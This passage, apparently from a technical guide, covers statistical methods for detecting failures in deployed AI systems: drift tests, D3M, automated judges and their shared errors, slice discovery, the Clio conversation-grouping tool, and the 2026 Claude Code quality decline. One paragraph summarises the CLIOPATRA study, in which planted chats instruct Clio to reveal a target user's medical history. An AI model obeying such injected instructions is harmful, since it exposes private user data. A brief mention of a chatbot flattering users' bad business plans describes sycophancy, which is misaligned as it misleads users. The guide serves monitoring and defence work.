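The simplest proxy is a change in the inputs. Staff compare recent cases with those from the time of approval, often with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This works well for detecting a broken data feed, such as a field that suddenly contains only blanks. It also flags harmless changes, such as a new customer whose invoices look unusual but are easy to read. With 100,000 cases a day, a rise in one region's share of the traffic from 10% to 10.5% between two days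 is 3.7 standard errors, which is highly statistically significant but may not matter in practice. Comparing inputs also misses a faulty program update, because the update doesn't change the invoices.

Staff can also monitor the outputs. In the bank example, the approval rate falls from 60% to 55%, so counting approvals would reveal the change that doesn't show in the repayment data. The faulty invoice program would read a due date of 10/4 as 4 October instead of 10 April, and a count of due dates more than three months away would probably expose the error. Such counts can detect small changes because they include every decision. Suppose the system in the running example normally refuses 20,000 cases a day and all 580 extra errors are wrongful refusals. If cases are independent, the daily total typically varies by about 126 by chance, so an increase of 580 stands out on the first day. But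 if the refusal rate normally varies by a percentage point from day to day, the increase would not stand out.

A system's outputs can change harmlessly because some correct answers become more or less common, which Dolin and colleagues call *label shift*. For example, a diagnostic program should report more flu in winter. Counting outputs also misses errors that cancel out, such as when an update makes a system wrongly refuse 300 people and wrongly approve 300 others.

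The system's average *confidence* may fall when it receives blurred scans or unfamiliar documents. If the confidence scores are well calibrated, so that 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct, the average also estimates accuracy. But calibration can fail in the same conditions that staff want to detect. Confidence can also fall because the cases are harder, even if the system still gets them right, or because a new version calculates its scores differently. It may not fall at all when the system is confidently wrong, as with the misread invoice dates.

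Disagreement between models often reveals cases that the training data don't settle, because models that agree on familiar cases may treat an unfamiliar one differently. It can also be a false alarm, for example when the second model is simply worse than the first on some new type of document. Comparing models misses errors they share, which are likely if developers trained both on the same outdated examples.

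A more basic limit is that none of the four signals can detect a change in the correct answers P(*Y* | *X*) if the mix of inputs P(*X*) and the models stay the same. Staff calculate the signals only from the inputs *X* and the models' outputs, so the signals' distribution doesn't change either. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will therefore raise an alarm 5% of the time both before and after the failure, no matter how many cases staff collect.

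Suppose a government raises the income limit for a benefit and nobody updates the system that processes applications. The same kinds of families apply, and the system refuses the same ones with the same confidence, but some of those refusals are now wrong. Only information about the new rule can reveal the failure. It could come, for example, from a reviewer who applies the rule, a second model updated to reflect it, or a dated list of legal changes.

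### D3M: monitoring disagreement without labels

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tried to separate harmful changes in the inputs from harmless ones. Their method, D3M, measures disagreement among many versions of one model:

1. **Train.** Developers build a classifier whose last layer produces a probability distribution over scores instead of one fixed set. Drawing from this distribution gives many slightly different versions of the model, all meant to fit the training data about equally well.
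2. **Calibrate.** They take a batch of ordinary cases set aside earlier and compare the answers of each version with the main model's answers. They record the highest share of cases on which any version disagrees, and repeat this for many batches.
3. **Deploy.** They calculate the same figure for a batch of live cases. With a significance level of 10%, they raise an alarm if it is at least as high as the top 10% of the calibration figures.

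Versions of the model that fit the training data should agree on similar cases but may differ on unfamiliar ones, where the main model is also more likely to be wrong. The live system doesn't need labels or the original training data, which hospitals may not be allowed to keep using. But an operator who tested one batch a day at the 10% significance level would get a false alarm about every ten days. Staff also have to recalibrate after an update, and any disagreement the update causes on ordinary cases then becomes part of the normal range.

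Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where the change was known to reduce accuracy. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm.

| Change in the data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Newly collected everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

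These rates are averages of ten runs. On the heart data with 50 cases, the standard deviation was 33 percentage points, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this variation as a shortcoming. An older method called Detectron, which needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring, detected 82%, 83% and 96% of the changes with 50 cases. D3M is therefore easier to run but not clearly better at detection.

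D3M's main advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms than the competing methods when a model's accuracy had hardly fallen. The team saw this after training a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days and applying it to later half-years. When the team trained a model on patients aged 18–52 and added patients of other ages, accuracy fell clearly, and every method detected the change.

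D3M's mathematical guarantees apply to an idealized version of the method and to decisions with two possible answers. They assume that the relationship between inputs and correct answers has not changed, so they don't cover the benefit example. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a case where the idealized method fails no matter how many samples it has. If the versions can disagree as much on ordinary cases as on the new ones, harmful changes trigger alarms hardly more often than harmless ones. Training the main model better makes this less likely.

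### Automated judges

An *automated judge* is a language model that grades another system's outputs. Unlike the other proxies, it can detect a changed rule if staff put the new rule in its instructions. It can also grade far more decisions than people can, which *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described as a main benefit. The same paper found that judges tended to favor the answer shown first, and to favor longer answers even when they were no better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds that small changes in a judge's instructions can affect its verdicts, and that most evaluation systems still treat the verdicts as ground truth or apply only rough corrections.

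Suppose a judge in the running example grades all 100,000 decisions a day and flags 70% of the wrong ones and 3% of the correct ones:

before the update: 1,000 × 0.70 + 99,000 × 0.03 = 3,670 flags

after the update: 1,580 × 0.70 + 98,420 × 0.03 ≈ 4,059 flags

The judge normally flags 3.67% of decisions as errors, more than three times the true error rate. Its flags could still reveal the failure on the first day, because the update adds 389 flags and chance moves the daily count by only about 60. But the flags alone can't show whether the system or the judge has got worse. The count would rise by almost the same amount if the judge's provider changed the judge so that it flagged 3.4% of correct decisions instead of 3%.

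Staff therefore need some human labels to measure the judge's mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's rates of true and false flags on a small labeled set and uses them in a statistical test. This resembles the earlier correction for human reviewers. *Prediction-powered inference* instead measures the difference between the judge's average and the human reviewers' average.

### Prediction-powered inference

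In its simplest form, the estimate is

*J* on unlabeled cases + (*H* on labeled cases − *J* on labeled cases)

where *J* is the share of decisions that the judge flags and *H* is the share that people find to be wrong. Suppose the judge flags 4.06% of the unreviewed decisions after the update. Among the 500 that staff reviewed, they found 8 errors (1.6%) and the judge flagged 20 (4.0%). The estimated error rate is

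4.06% + (1.6% − 4.0%) = 1.66%

If staff choose the labeled cases at random, the judge's bias cancels out on average, however bad the judge is. The result still contains any mistakes the human reviewers make.

Removing the bias doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. This judge and the reviewers disagree on about 3.4% of decisions, more than twice the share that is actually wrong, so the correction is noisy. Adding the judge raises the estimate's standard error from 0.56 percentage points, using the 500 human reviews alone, to 0.82.

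To prevent this, the refined version used by Zhang and colleagues multiplies both *J* terms by a weight η. Its best value is

η = Cov(*H*, *J*) ÷ ((1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(*J*))

*n* is the number of labeled cases and *N* the number of unlabeled ones. The covariance measures how closely the human and automated verdicts vary together. In this example η is about 0.27, which lowers the standard error to 0.51 points. The judge's 99,500 extra verdicts reduce the error about as much as 110 more human reviews would. Operators have to estimate η from earlier data, because choosing it with the current data could bias the result.

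When the judge grades a very large number of cases, this method reduces the variance by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Halving the number of human labels therefore requires ρ² = 0.5. At an error rate of 1.58%, even a judge that caught every error would achieve this only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 1.6% of correct decisions. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the system under evaluation is at the frontier, so that no better judge is available, correcting a judge's bias can't save more than half of the human labels. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

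### How much sooner the alarm comes

Zhang and colleagues used this estimator in the anytime-valid rule described in the previous section. At each step, their monitor received one labeled case and 15 unlabeled ones. They limited the total chance of a false alarm to 25%, which is high for an operator who has to investigate every alarm.

In one test, a small language model answered questions from school, medical and common-sense exams. From step 200, the researchers gave it harder questions, chosen because a larger model had also failed on them. In another test, they added more and more noise to the pictures an image classifier had to label.

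| | Language-model test | Image test |
|---|---|---|
| True running error rate passes the limit | Step 280 | Step 600 |
| Alarm with labels and automated verdicts | About step 500 | About step 760 |
| Alarm with labels alone | About step 530 | About step 800 |
| Alarm without labels | Not reported | None during the test |

Once the running error rate had passed the limit, the automated verdicts shortened the delay modestly, from 250 steps to 220 in the language test and from 200 to 160 in the image test. The 30 steps saved in the language test correspond to 30 human labels and 480 decisions. Most of the delay remained, partly because the rule's running average dilutes recent errors. The monitor without labels raised no alarm, even though the error rate had passed the limit.

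Better judges led to earlier alarms. In the language test, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest judge, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 cut the delay after the limit by about a third compared with labels alone. The weight η mattered most for weaker judges. With η fixed at 1, the alarm with the weakest judge came at step 528, almost the same as with no judge.

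The method saves labeling work, but it needs fresh labels at every step, so it can't overcome label delay. If a bank's latest known loan outcomes are a year old, it can only correct its judge's grades for last year's loans. The labeled cases must also represent the unlabeled ones, so repayment records from approved applicants aren't enough to correct the judge's verdicts on refused applicants.

### Shared blind spots

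A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the system it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

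Some of this agreement may come from plausible wrong options that could mislead people too. Models from the same company agreed more often, but using different providers doesn't guarantee that errors will be independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for shared providers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

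Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, counting another model's answer as correct whenever it matched the judge's own. Judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because shared mistakes counted as correct answers. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own were mistaken.

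Other tasks show similar patterns. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A panel of judges may not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but was often outvoted.

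Suppose the judge in the running example also reads ambiguous dates month first, so it flags only 10% of the new errors instead of 70%. The update then adds about 41 flags a day instead of 389, too few to notice when chance alone moves the count by 60. Prediction-powered inference would still give an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but almost all the evidence of the failure would come from the 500 human reviews.

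Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of model and judge against ground truth. Staff should repeat that check after updating either one, and count how many of the system's known errors the judge accepts as well as how often the two disagree. They can also use checks that don't depend on a language model. For invoices, a few lines of code could flag any due date that falls before the invoice date or more than three months after it, regardless of how the judge interprets 5/4.

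## Finding the group of cases that is failing

An alarm on the overall error rate doesn't show which cases are failing. It also comes late, because unaffected cases dilute the failures in the overall rate. In the running example, about 490 of the 500 daily reviews go to cases that the update didn't affect. The other ten go to the failing slice, so staff can chart it separately without doing extra reviews.

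On that chart, a CUSUM (the running score of evidence described earlier) compares an error rate of 30% with one of 1%. Each wrong decision adds ln(0.30 ÷ 0.01), or 3.40, to the score, and each correct one subtracts 0.35. With a threshold of 9.2, three errors raise an alarm if at most two correct decisions come between the first and the last, and four errors raise one if at most twelve do.

| | All traffic | Failing slice |
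|---|---|---|
| Reviews a day | 500 | 10 |
| Error rate before and after | 1% and 1.58% | 1% and 30% |
| Average evidence per review after the update | 0.00144 | 0.78 |
| Average evidence per day | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| Threshold | 4.7 | 9.2 |
| False-alarm interval | 200 days | About 10,000 days |
| Average delay | 5.4 days | 1.3 days (13 reviews) |

The slice gets a fiftieth of the reviews, but its chart gains almost eleven times as much evidence a day as the overall chart. The slice's chart has a higher threshold because staff don't know which slice will fail and have to keep a chart for each of the 50. If each chart raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, all 50 together raise one about every 200 days, the same rate as the single overall chart. The update causes about 750 wrong decisions before the slice's chart raises an alarm, compared with about 3,100 before the overall chart does.

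Staff wouldn't know in advance that the error rate would rise to 30%, but a chart tuned to 10% would need only about one more review. The number of slices matters much more. With 500 slices, each would get one review a day, so the same 13 reviews would take 13 days. Each slice also needs its own baseline, as in the clustering test.

These charts are poor at detecting a slight decline that affects every slice, so staff still need the overall chart. Running both kinds halves the time between false alarms to about 100 days unless staff raise the thresholds.

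### The price of looking in many places

The clustering test described earlier put the chance of three errors from one particular slice in a normal day's review at about 1.5 in 10,000. If staff check all 50 slices, the chance that at least one of them produces such a cluster is at most

50 × 0.000155 ≈ 0.8%

This uses the *union bound*, the rule that the chance of at least one of several things happening is no more than the sum of their separate chances. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) derives the *Bonferroni correction* from the same bound. To limit the total chance of a false lead to 5%, staff divide 5% by the number of slices, which gives 0.1% here, and pursue only results less likely than that. Three errors in one slice still pass this test, but two don't, because some slice will have two on about one normal day in five.

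An automatic search can involve far more comparisons. Five attributes with ten values each give 50 slices using one attribute, 1,000 using two and 10,000 using three. Across all 11,050 slices, staff should expect one or two results as unlikely as 1.5 in 10,000 even when nothing is wrong.

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false lead, so it can discard real leads when several slices fail together. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of leads that are false. Staff rank the slices by how probable their errors would be under normal conditions, lowest first. With 50 slices and a 5% limit on the false discovery rate, they compare the *k*th probability with *k* × 5% ÷ 50. Suppose the three smallest probabilities are 0.08%, 0.19% and 0.28%. Only the first meets Bonferroni's limit of 0.1%, but all three meet their Benjamini–Hochberg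 limits of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%.

*Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) points out that this procedure needs all the results at once, whereas monitoring produces new ones every day. One solution, *alpha-investing*, treats the permitted chance of a false lead as a budget. Each test uses some of it and each discovery restores some. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) introduced two rules, LOND and LORD, that keep the false discovery rate below a chosen level as results arrive. But an operator who tests 50 slices daily runs 18,250 tests a year and has only two real failures to discover, so discoveries would rarely restore the budget.

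Applying false-discovery control to alarm charts has a similar drawback. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), the threshold can rise over time, so a failure that starts late takes a long time to detect. Setting a false-alarm interval for each stream, as in the table above, avoids this and still roughly controls the number of false alarms across all streams in a given period. It is probably better to use this method for daily charts and Benjamini–Hochberg only for one-off searches after an alarm.

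Staff can also check a suspected slice on fresh data. In the running example, reviewing 50 new random cases from the slice would cost $100. On average, staff would find 0.5 errors if the slice were healthy and 15 if it had the error rate seen after the update. Because they chose the slice before seeing these cases, they don't need to correct for the other 49 slices.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested JANUS, a procedure that looks for error patterns in one part of the data and rechecks them on the other. In the first part, it uses randomly shuffled labels to see how large a difference chance can produce. They tested it on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to 160 questions about codes hidden in linked tables. Half of the questions required a longer chain of lookups, and the model got 65% of those wrong, compared with 7.5% of the rest. JANUS confirmed six patterns,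 but five described the same difficulty with long chains. Likewise, when staff get five alarms from overlapping groups of cases, there may be only one failure to repair.

The second check was more useful than the shuffled labels. When Repantis and colleagues scrambled the errors so that no real pattern remained, Benjamini–Hochberg still reported at least one pattern in about 5–7% of runs. Rechecking on the other data cut that rate to about 1.5%. With the same recheck, JANUS reported false patterns in 3–9% of runs.

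Strict checks on small samples also miss real differences. JANUS confirmed nothing in samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks. In simulations with samples of these sizes, it confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points in less than 10% of runs. The difference had to be about 36–47 points for JANUS to confirm it in 80% of runs.

### Lists and combinations

The simplest way to define slices is to list them in advance. Staff choose attributes already in the logs, such as region, software version, hardware and document type, then set a baseline and keep a chart for each value. They know exactly which cases belong to each slice, so when an alarm goes off they can directly list the decisions to correct.

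A fixed list can still help even when its slices are too broad. Suppose the 2,000 failing cases all come from a region with 20,000 cases a day. The region's error rate rises from 1% to 3.9%, and its 100 daily reviews provide about 2.4 units of evidence. That is a third of what reviews of the exact slice would provide, but more than three times what reviews of the whole traffic would. The list works badly when the failing cases are scattered across all its values, for example when a fault affects one document type on one kind of server in every region.

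A program can find such combinations automatically. It turns every attribute into a yes-or-no condition, tries the conditions alone and together, drops groups with too few cases, and ranks the rest by error rate and size. One such program, SliceLine, found groups with high error rates in the benchmarks where JANUS confirmed nothing. Staff should therefore check the top-ranked groups on new cases before treating them as real failures.

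The choice of cutoff for a group can also mislead. If staff define "long document" as more than three pages, a few errors on four-page documents may make long documents look like a failing group, a pattern that disappears when the limit moves to five. *GH-ESD* (2025), which searches for errors within images, instead scores how strongly each case fits a description and looks for errors that become more common as the fit improves. This uses more of the data than a single cutoff, but it would miss a fault that has a real cutoff, such as one that starts after exactly an hour.

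### When nobody recorded the relevant attribute

A list or a search over logged attributes can't isolate a slice if the logs don't record what its cases share. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, and often made mistakes on patients without one. The hospital's records may not mention the drain, so staff could compare age groups and scanners without finding the cause.

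Sometimes staff can calculate the missing attribute from data they already have. An invoice log probably has no field for "ambiguous date", but a line of code can mark every date whose day is 12 or lower. Otherwise, people or a language model can label a sample of wrong and correct cases for attributes that seem relevant, although someone has to guess the right one. An operator can also start recording the attribute, but older decisions will remain hard to search for it.

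A recorded attribute may partly overlap with the missing one. If a slice of 2,000 cases contains 1,000 from the failing group, its error rate rises to 15.5% and it supplies about 2.9 units of evidence a day, which is enough for an early alarm. But if staff then corrected only this slice, the other half of the affected people would still be treated wrongly.

*Slice discovery* methods try to find failing groups without knowing the attribute. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) lists the usual steps:

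1. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that similar cases have similar numbers.
2. Some methods reduce these lists to fewer dimensions.
3. A clustering algorithm groups cases whose numbers are close together.
4. The program ranks the groups by the model's accuracy on them.

People then look at the worst-performing groups and try to describe what their members have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) treats such a description as a hypothesis that needs validation. For example, a person who sees four blurred photographs of dogs may conclude that the model fails on blurred images when it actually fails on dogs.

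Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how often the algorithms find the right group. They built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a model that did badly on at least one known group. Some groups were rare in the training data, some had unreliable labels, and some were exceptions to a misleading association the model had learned. Earlier methods found the group in at most 23% of the tests. Domino, which uses embeddings shared by inputs and text, found the group in 36% of the tests and produced its exact name in 35% of the tests.

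Even the best method in that comparison missed almost two-thirds of the groups, and its task was in some ways easier than an operator's because every failing group existed and had a name in the dataset. The results are from 2022 and don't include text, so they aren't a good estimate of what current methods can do with a chatbot's answers.

A readable description of a group can also be wrong. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) note in *CB-SLICE* that most methods take their explanations from a separate language model, which has no access to how the failing model reached its answers. CB-SLICE uses models that first estimate readable concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then base the diagnosis on them. It groups the errors by these concept scores and changes one concept at a time to see which ones link the errors in a group. The explanation is therefore based on the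 model's own calculation, but the method works only for models built in this way.

Konforti and colleagues also warn that some groups contain only noisy failures. They rank groups higher when their members are close together and receive the same wrong answer, and rank very small groups lower. In the running example, the main obstacle would be the small number of errors. A day's reviews find only about three from the slice, so staff would have to wait weeks or review many more cases before clustering could help.

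If none of these methods finds the slice, staff have only the overall chart. They learn of the failure after 5.4 days instead of 1.3 and still don't know which decisions to correct.

### Grouping conversations with a language model

Chatbot conversations rarely have a recorded topic, and a list of topics written in advance would miss unexpected ones. *Clio*, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, describes a system that Anthropic built to group conversations without staff having to read them. A language model first answers fixed questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, while ordinary code records facts such as the number of turns. An embedding model then converts the answers into numbers, and a clustering algorithm uses these to group similar answers. A more capable language model reads a sample of answers from each group, writes a title and description, and arranges the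 groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 at the time. In the running example, that would be about the price of 25 human reviews.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations that they generated in 15 languages on 20 broad topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. These figures measure how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, not how well it finds failures. Clio could correctly group conversations about tax returns without showing that the tax advice in them is wrong.

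To find failures, analysts have to add some measure of quality and compare it across groups. Tamkin and colleagues did this for the classifiers that flag harmful conversations at Anthropic. They asked Claude to rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups where the ratings and the flags disagreed. The classifiers were wrongly flagging requests for help with résumés and questions about the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison uncovered these systematic failures without anyone having to think of the topics beforehand.

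The comparison treated Claude's ratings as ground truth. On 200 conversations, their rank correlation with human ratings was 0.84, which is good, but Claude and the classifiers could still share some mistakes. The groups can also exaggerate problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if analysts ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a fault even where there was none, and advises including an answer such as "nothing notable". Anthropic (2026), which now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, adds that badly worded questions can put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the original conversations.

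Clio protects privacy in four stages. The model leaves private details out of its answers about each conversation, and the program drops groups with too few conversations or accounts. The model then leaves private details out of the group descriptions, and another model removes any description that still contains them. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group descriptions.

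Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed that an attacker might defeat these protections by planting conversations. They ran a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats and assumed that the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The planted chats were placed in the same group as the target's chat and contained instructions to reveal that chat's details. The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, with almost no wrong answers.

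Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic. It also reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit didn't test the kind of attacker they describe. The dispute mainly concerns published descriptions. An operator that uses such a tool to look for faults can limit the results to a few staff, which removes the attacker's easiest way of seeing them.

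The protections also limit what Clio can find. A minimum group size hides a failure while it affects only a few people, which is when early detection would help most. For safety investigations, Anthropic omits the size limits and the final audit, and gives a small number of authorized staff access to results they can trace to accounts. Even then, Clio doesn't support analysis by geography. It also groups conversations by content, so the conversations affected by a server-dependent fault would be scattered across hundreds of topics.

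### Three changes to Claude Code

The decline in Claude Code's quality in March and April 2026 shows how hard it can be to recognize from overall results that several groups of cases are failing. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, two of which appeared earlier as examples of faults that testing missed.

| Change | Active | Affected cases | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, for users who kept the default | Answers seemed less intelligent |
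| Faulty clearing of old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Prompt line limiting the length of answers | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Worse coding |

Two of the changes overlapped for almost two weeks, and none was active between April 10 and April 16. Together, their effects looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Neither internal use nor evaluations initially reproduced the problems.

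Anthropic made the first change, lowering the default effort from high to medium, deliberately. At high effort, the assistant sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen, and in internal tests medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Anthropic announced the change and later made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default. It restored the higher default after users said they preferred better answers to faster ones. The company knew which cases it had changed but misjudged what users wanted.

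The second change was meant to save money for users who returned to an old session. The system's temporary copy of the conversation would have expired by then, so Anthropic chose to drop the old reasoning instead of processing it again. A bug repeated this on every later turn, so a message sent during a task removed even the reasoning for that task. The system also kept reprocessing text it could otherwise have reused, which Anthropic believes led to complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. A tool that grouped complaints by their wording would probably have separated those about forgetfulness from those about usage limits, although they had the same cause.

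Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm this bug. A slice based on idle time, which staff could have calculated from message timestamps, might have exposed it sooner. Suppose 5% of messages came from sessions that had been idle, and the share of bad answers there rose from 5% to 20% (invented figures). The overall share would have risen only from 5% to 5.75%.

A group of cases that makes up a small share of total traffic can still make up most of one person's work. Anthropic called these sessions a corner case, but Willison had 11 of them open when he read the company's account, and he estimated that he wrote more prompts in such sessions than in new ones.

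Anthropic found that the prompt line was harmful by removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. Only one evaluation in the broader set showed the 3% drop, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks solved, an evaluation would need about 2,900 independent tasks for each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Running the same tasks with both prompts could reduce that number. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran, so it is hard to judge how easily one of them could have dropped by chance. But removing the line had little downside, so it made no sense to wait for stronger evidence.

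Anthropic said more of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public, and every change to the prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model. Changes that might reduce the quality of answers will also get a longer trial period and a gradual release. Anthropic is giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code, because Opus 4.7 found the idle-session bug when it had that context, although Opus 4.6 didn't. These measures concentrate on testing and release, and they don't include charts of live quality for separate groups of sessions, such as those that have been idle. Such charts would help catch the next fault that gets through.

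## Complaints, appeals and incident reports

In both of Anthropic's quality declines, in 2025 and 2026, users complained before the company's own tests showed a fault. Complaints are easy for an operator to collect and can come from any part of the traffic, including slices that nobody thought to define. But they come only from people who notice a mistake and choose to report it.

### From wrong decisions to complaints

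The expected number of reports about a failure is

traffic × failure rate × share who notice × share of those who report

Suppose that 20% of people who get a wrong decision notice it, and 5% of those complain (both figures are invented). The failing slice in the running example then produces

2,000 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 6 complaints a day

from 600 wrong decisions. Suppose also that the operator normally gets 100 complaints a day, 10 about the system's ordinary errors and 90 about other things, such as slow replies. The update raises the total to about 106. Nobody would notice, because chance alone moves the daily count by about 10. The 500 random reviews provide more than four times as much evidence a day, although complaints can come from 200 times as many decisions.

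A small change in how readily people complain can affect the number of complaints more than the failure does. If a simpler form made everyone 10% more likely to complain, the total would rise by 10 a day. The kind of mistake matters even more. If the update had misspelled the names of the same 2,000 people, 90% of them might notice and 10% of those might complain, so the operator would get 180 complaints a day about an almost harmless mistake.

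Complaints are much more useful when staff can link each one to the decision it concerns, because they can then count complaints for each slice of cases. Suppose a system receives 100 complaints a day, and 2 of them normally concern one slice. After an update causes failures in that slice, it accounts for about 8. Chance alone would produce 8 or more only about once in 900 days.

Staff can also check how many wrong decisions lead to complaints by looking up whether the people affected by wrong decisions found in random reviews had complained. These reviews find about 1,800 wrong decisions in a normal year, and with the shares assumed above, about 18 would have led to complaints. Asking users for more feedback also burdens them, and Rao and colleagues list this burden among the open questions in monitoring.

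### People who never complain

Some people don't know that a machine made a decision about them, or even that there was a decision. A job applicant rejected by an automated filter may hear nothing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, includes the case of Rebecca Green, an Australian patient. Software that transcribed her appointment with a urologist falsely recorded that she used illegal drugs. A patient who never saw such a record would not know to complain until another doctor acted on it.

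Some people who notice a mistake can't challenge it, because there is no appeal, the deadline has passed, or they are too ill to do the paperwork. If only 1% of the people who notice an error in the failing slice complain, instead of the usual 5%, the operator gets 1.2 complaints a day from 600 wrong decisions. A slice with a 6% error rate, whose users complain at the usual rate, would produce the same number of complaints.

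People have little reason to report a mistake that benefits or pleases them. An applicant who wrongly receives a refund will probably keep it, and a chatbot user may enjoy hearing that a bad business plan is brilliant. Satisfaction ratings can then make the failure look like a success, as the thumbs-up data did in the GPT-4o case described in the next section.

### Comparing the mix of complaints

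Drug regulators face a similar problem. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, but many cases go unreported, and the regulators often don't know how many people took the drug. *Disproportionality analysis* works around this by comparing the share of one drug's reports that name a particular side effect with the same share for all other drugs. Dividing the first share by the second gives the *proportional reporting ratio*.

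An operator can do the same with groups of users and types of complaint, as in this invented example.

| | Complaints naming a wrongful denial | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Everyone else | 60 | 3,540 | 3,600 |

(40 ÷ 400) ÷ (60 ÷ 3,600) = 10% ÷ 1.67% = 6

If wrongful denials made up the same share of complaints in every group, this group would have sent about 10 such complaints instead of 40. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 4.1 to 8.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the group had sent only 20 complaints, 2 of them about wrongful denials, the ratio would still be 6, but the interval would run from 1.6 to 23. Staff who calculate ratios for many groups and complaint types also need the corrections for multiple comparisons described in the previous section.

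The method doesn't need traffic figures, and it accounts for groups that complain more in general. If members of this group were twice as likely to complain about any problem, the figures would be 80 out of 800 and the ratio would not change.

However, a group can have a ratio of 6 without suffering six times as many wrongful denials. A charity might be helping its members complain about denials but not about anything else, or the group might have fewer other problems to complain about. A low ratio can also be misleading, because a failure that affects every group equally leaves the ratio at 1, and a larger failure in another group can lower it. If another group sent 300 additional complaints about wrongful denials, the comparison figure would become 360 out of 3,900, or 9.2%, and the first group's ratio would fall from 6 to 1.1. Staff should therefore use the ratio to choose which denials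 to review, and then calculate the error rate from a random sample of them.

Publicity can badly distort the ratio. Suppose a newspaper reports on wrongful denials in the group, and three times as many members then complain about them. The group's figures become 120 out of 480, or 25%, and the ratio rises to 15 even though the system makes no more mistakes than before.

Staff shouldn't discard the new complaints, because some may still come from real victims who hadn't realized what happened to them. Sorting complaints by the date of the decision instead of the date of the complaint can help. If an update caused the failure, the complaints should mostly concern decisions made after it. A news story will also prompt complaints about older decisions.

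### Appeals and overturned decisions

An appeal is usually better evidence than a complaint, because someone examines the case again. The *overturn rate*, the share of appeals that succeed, can indicate a failure, but it isn't the system's error rate.

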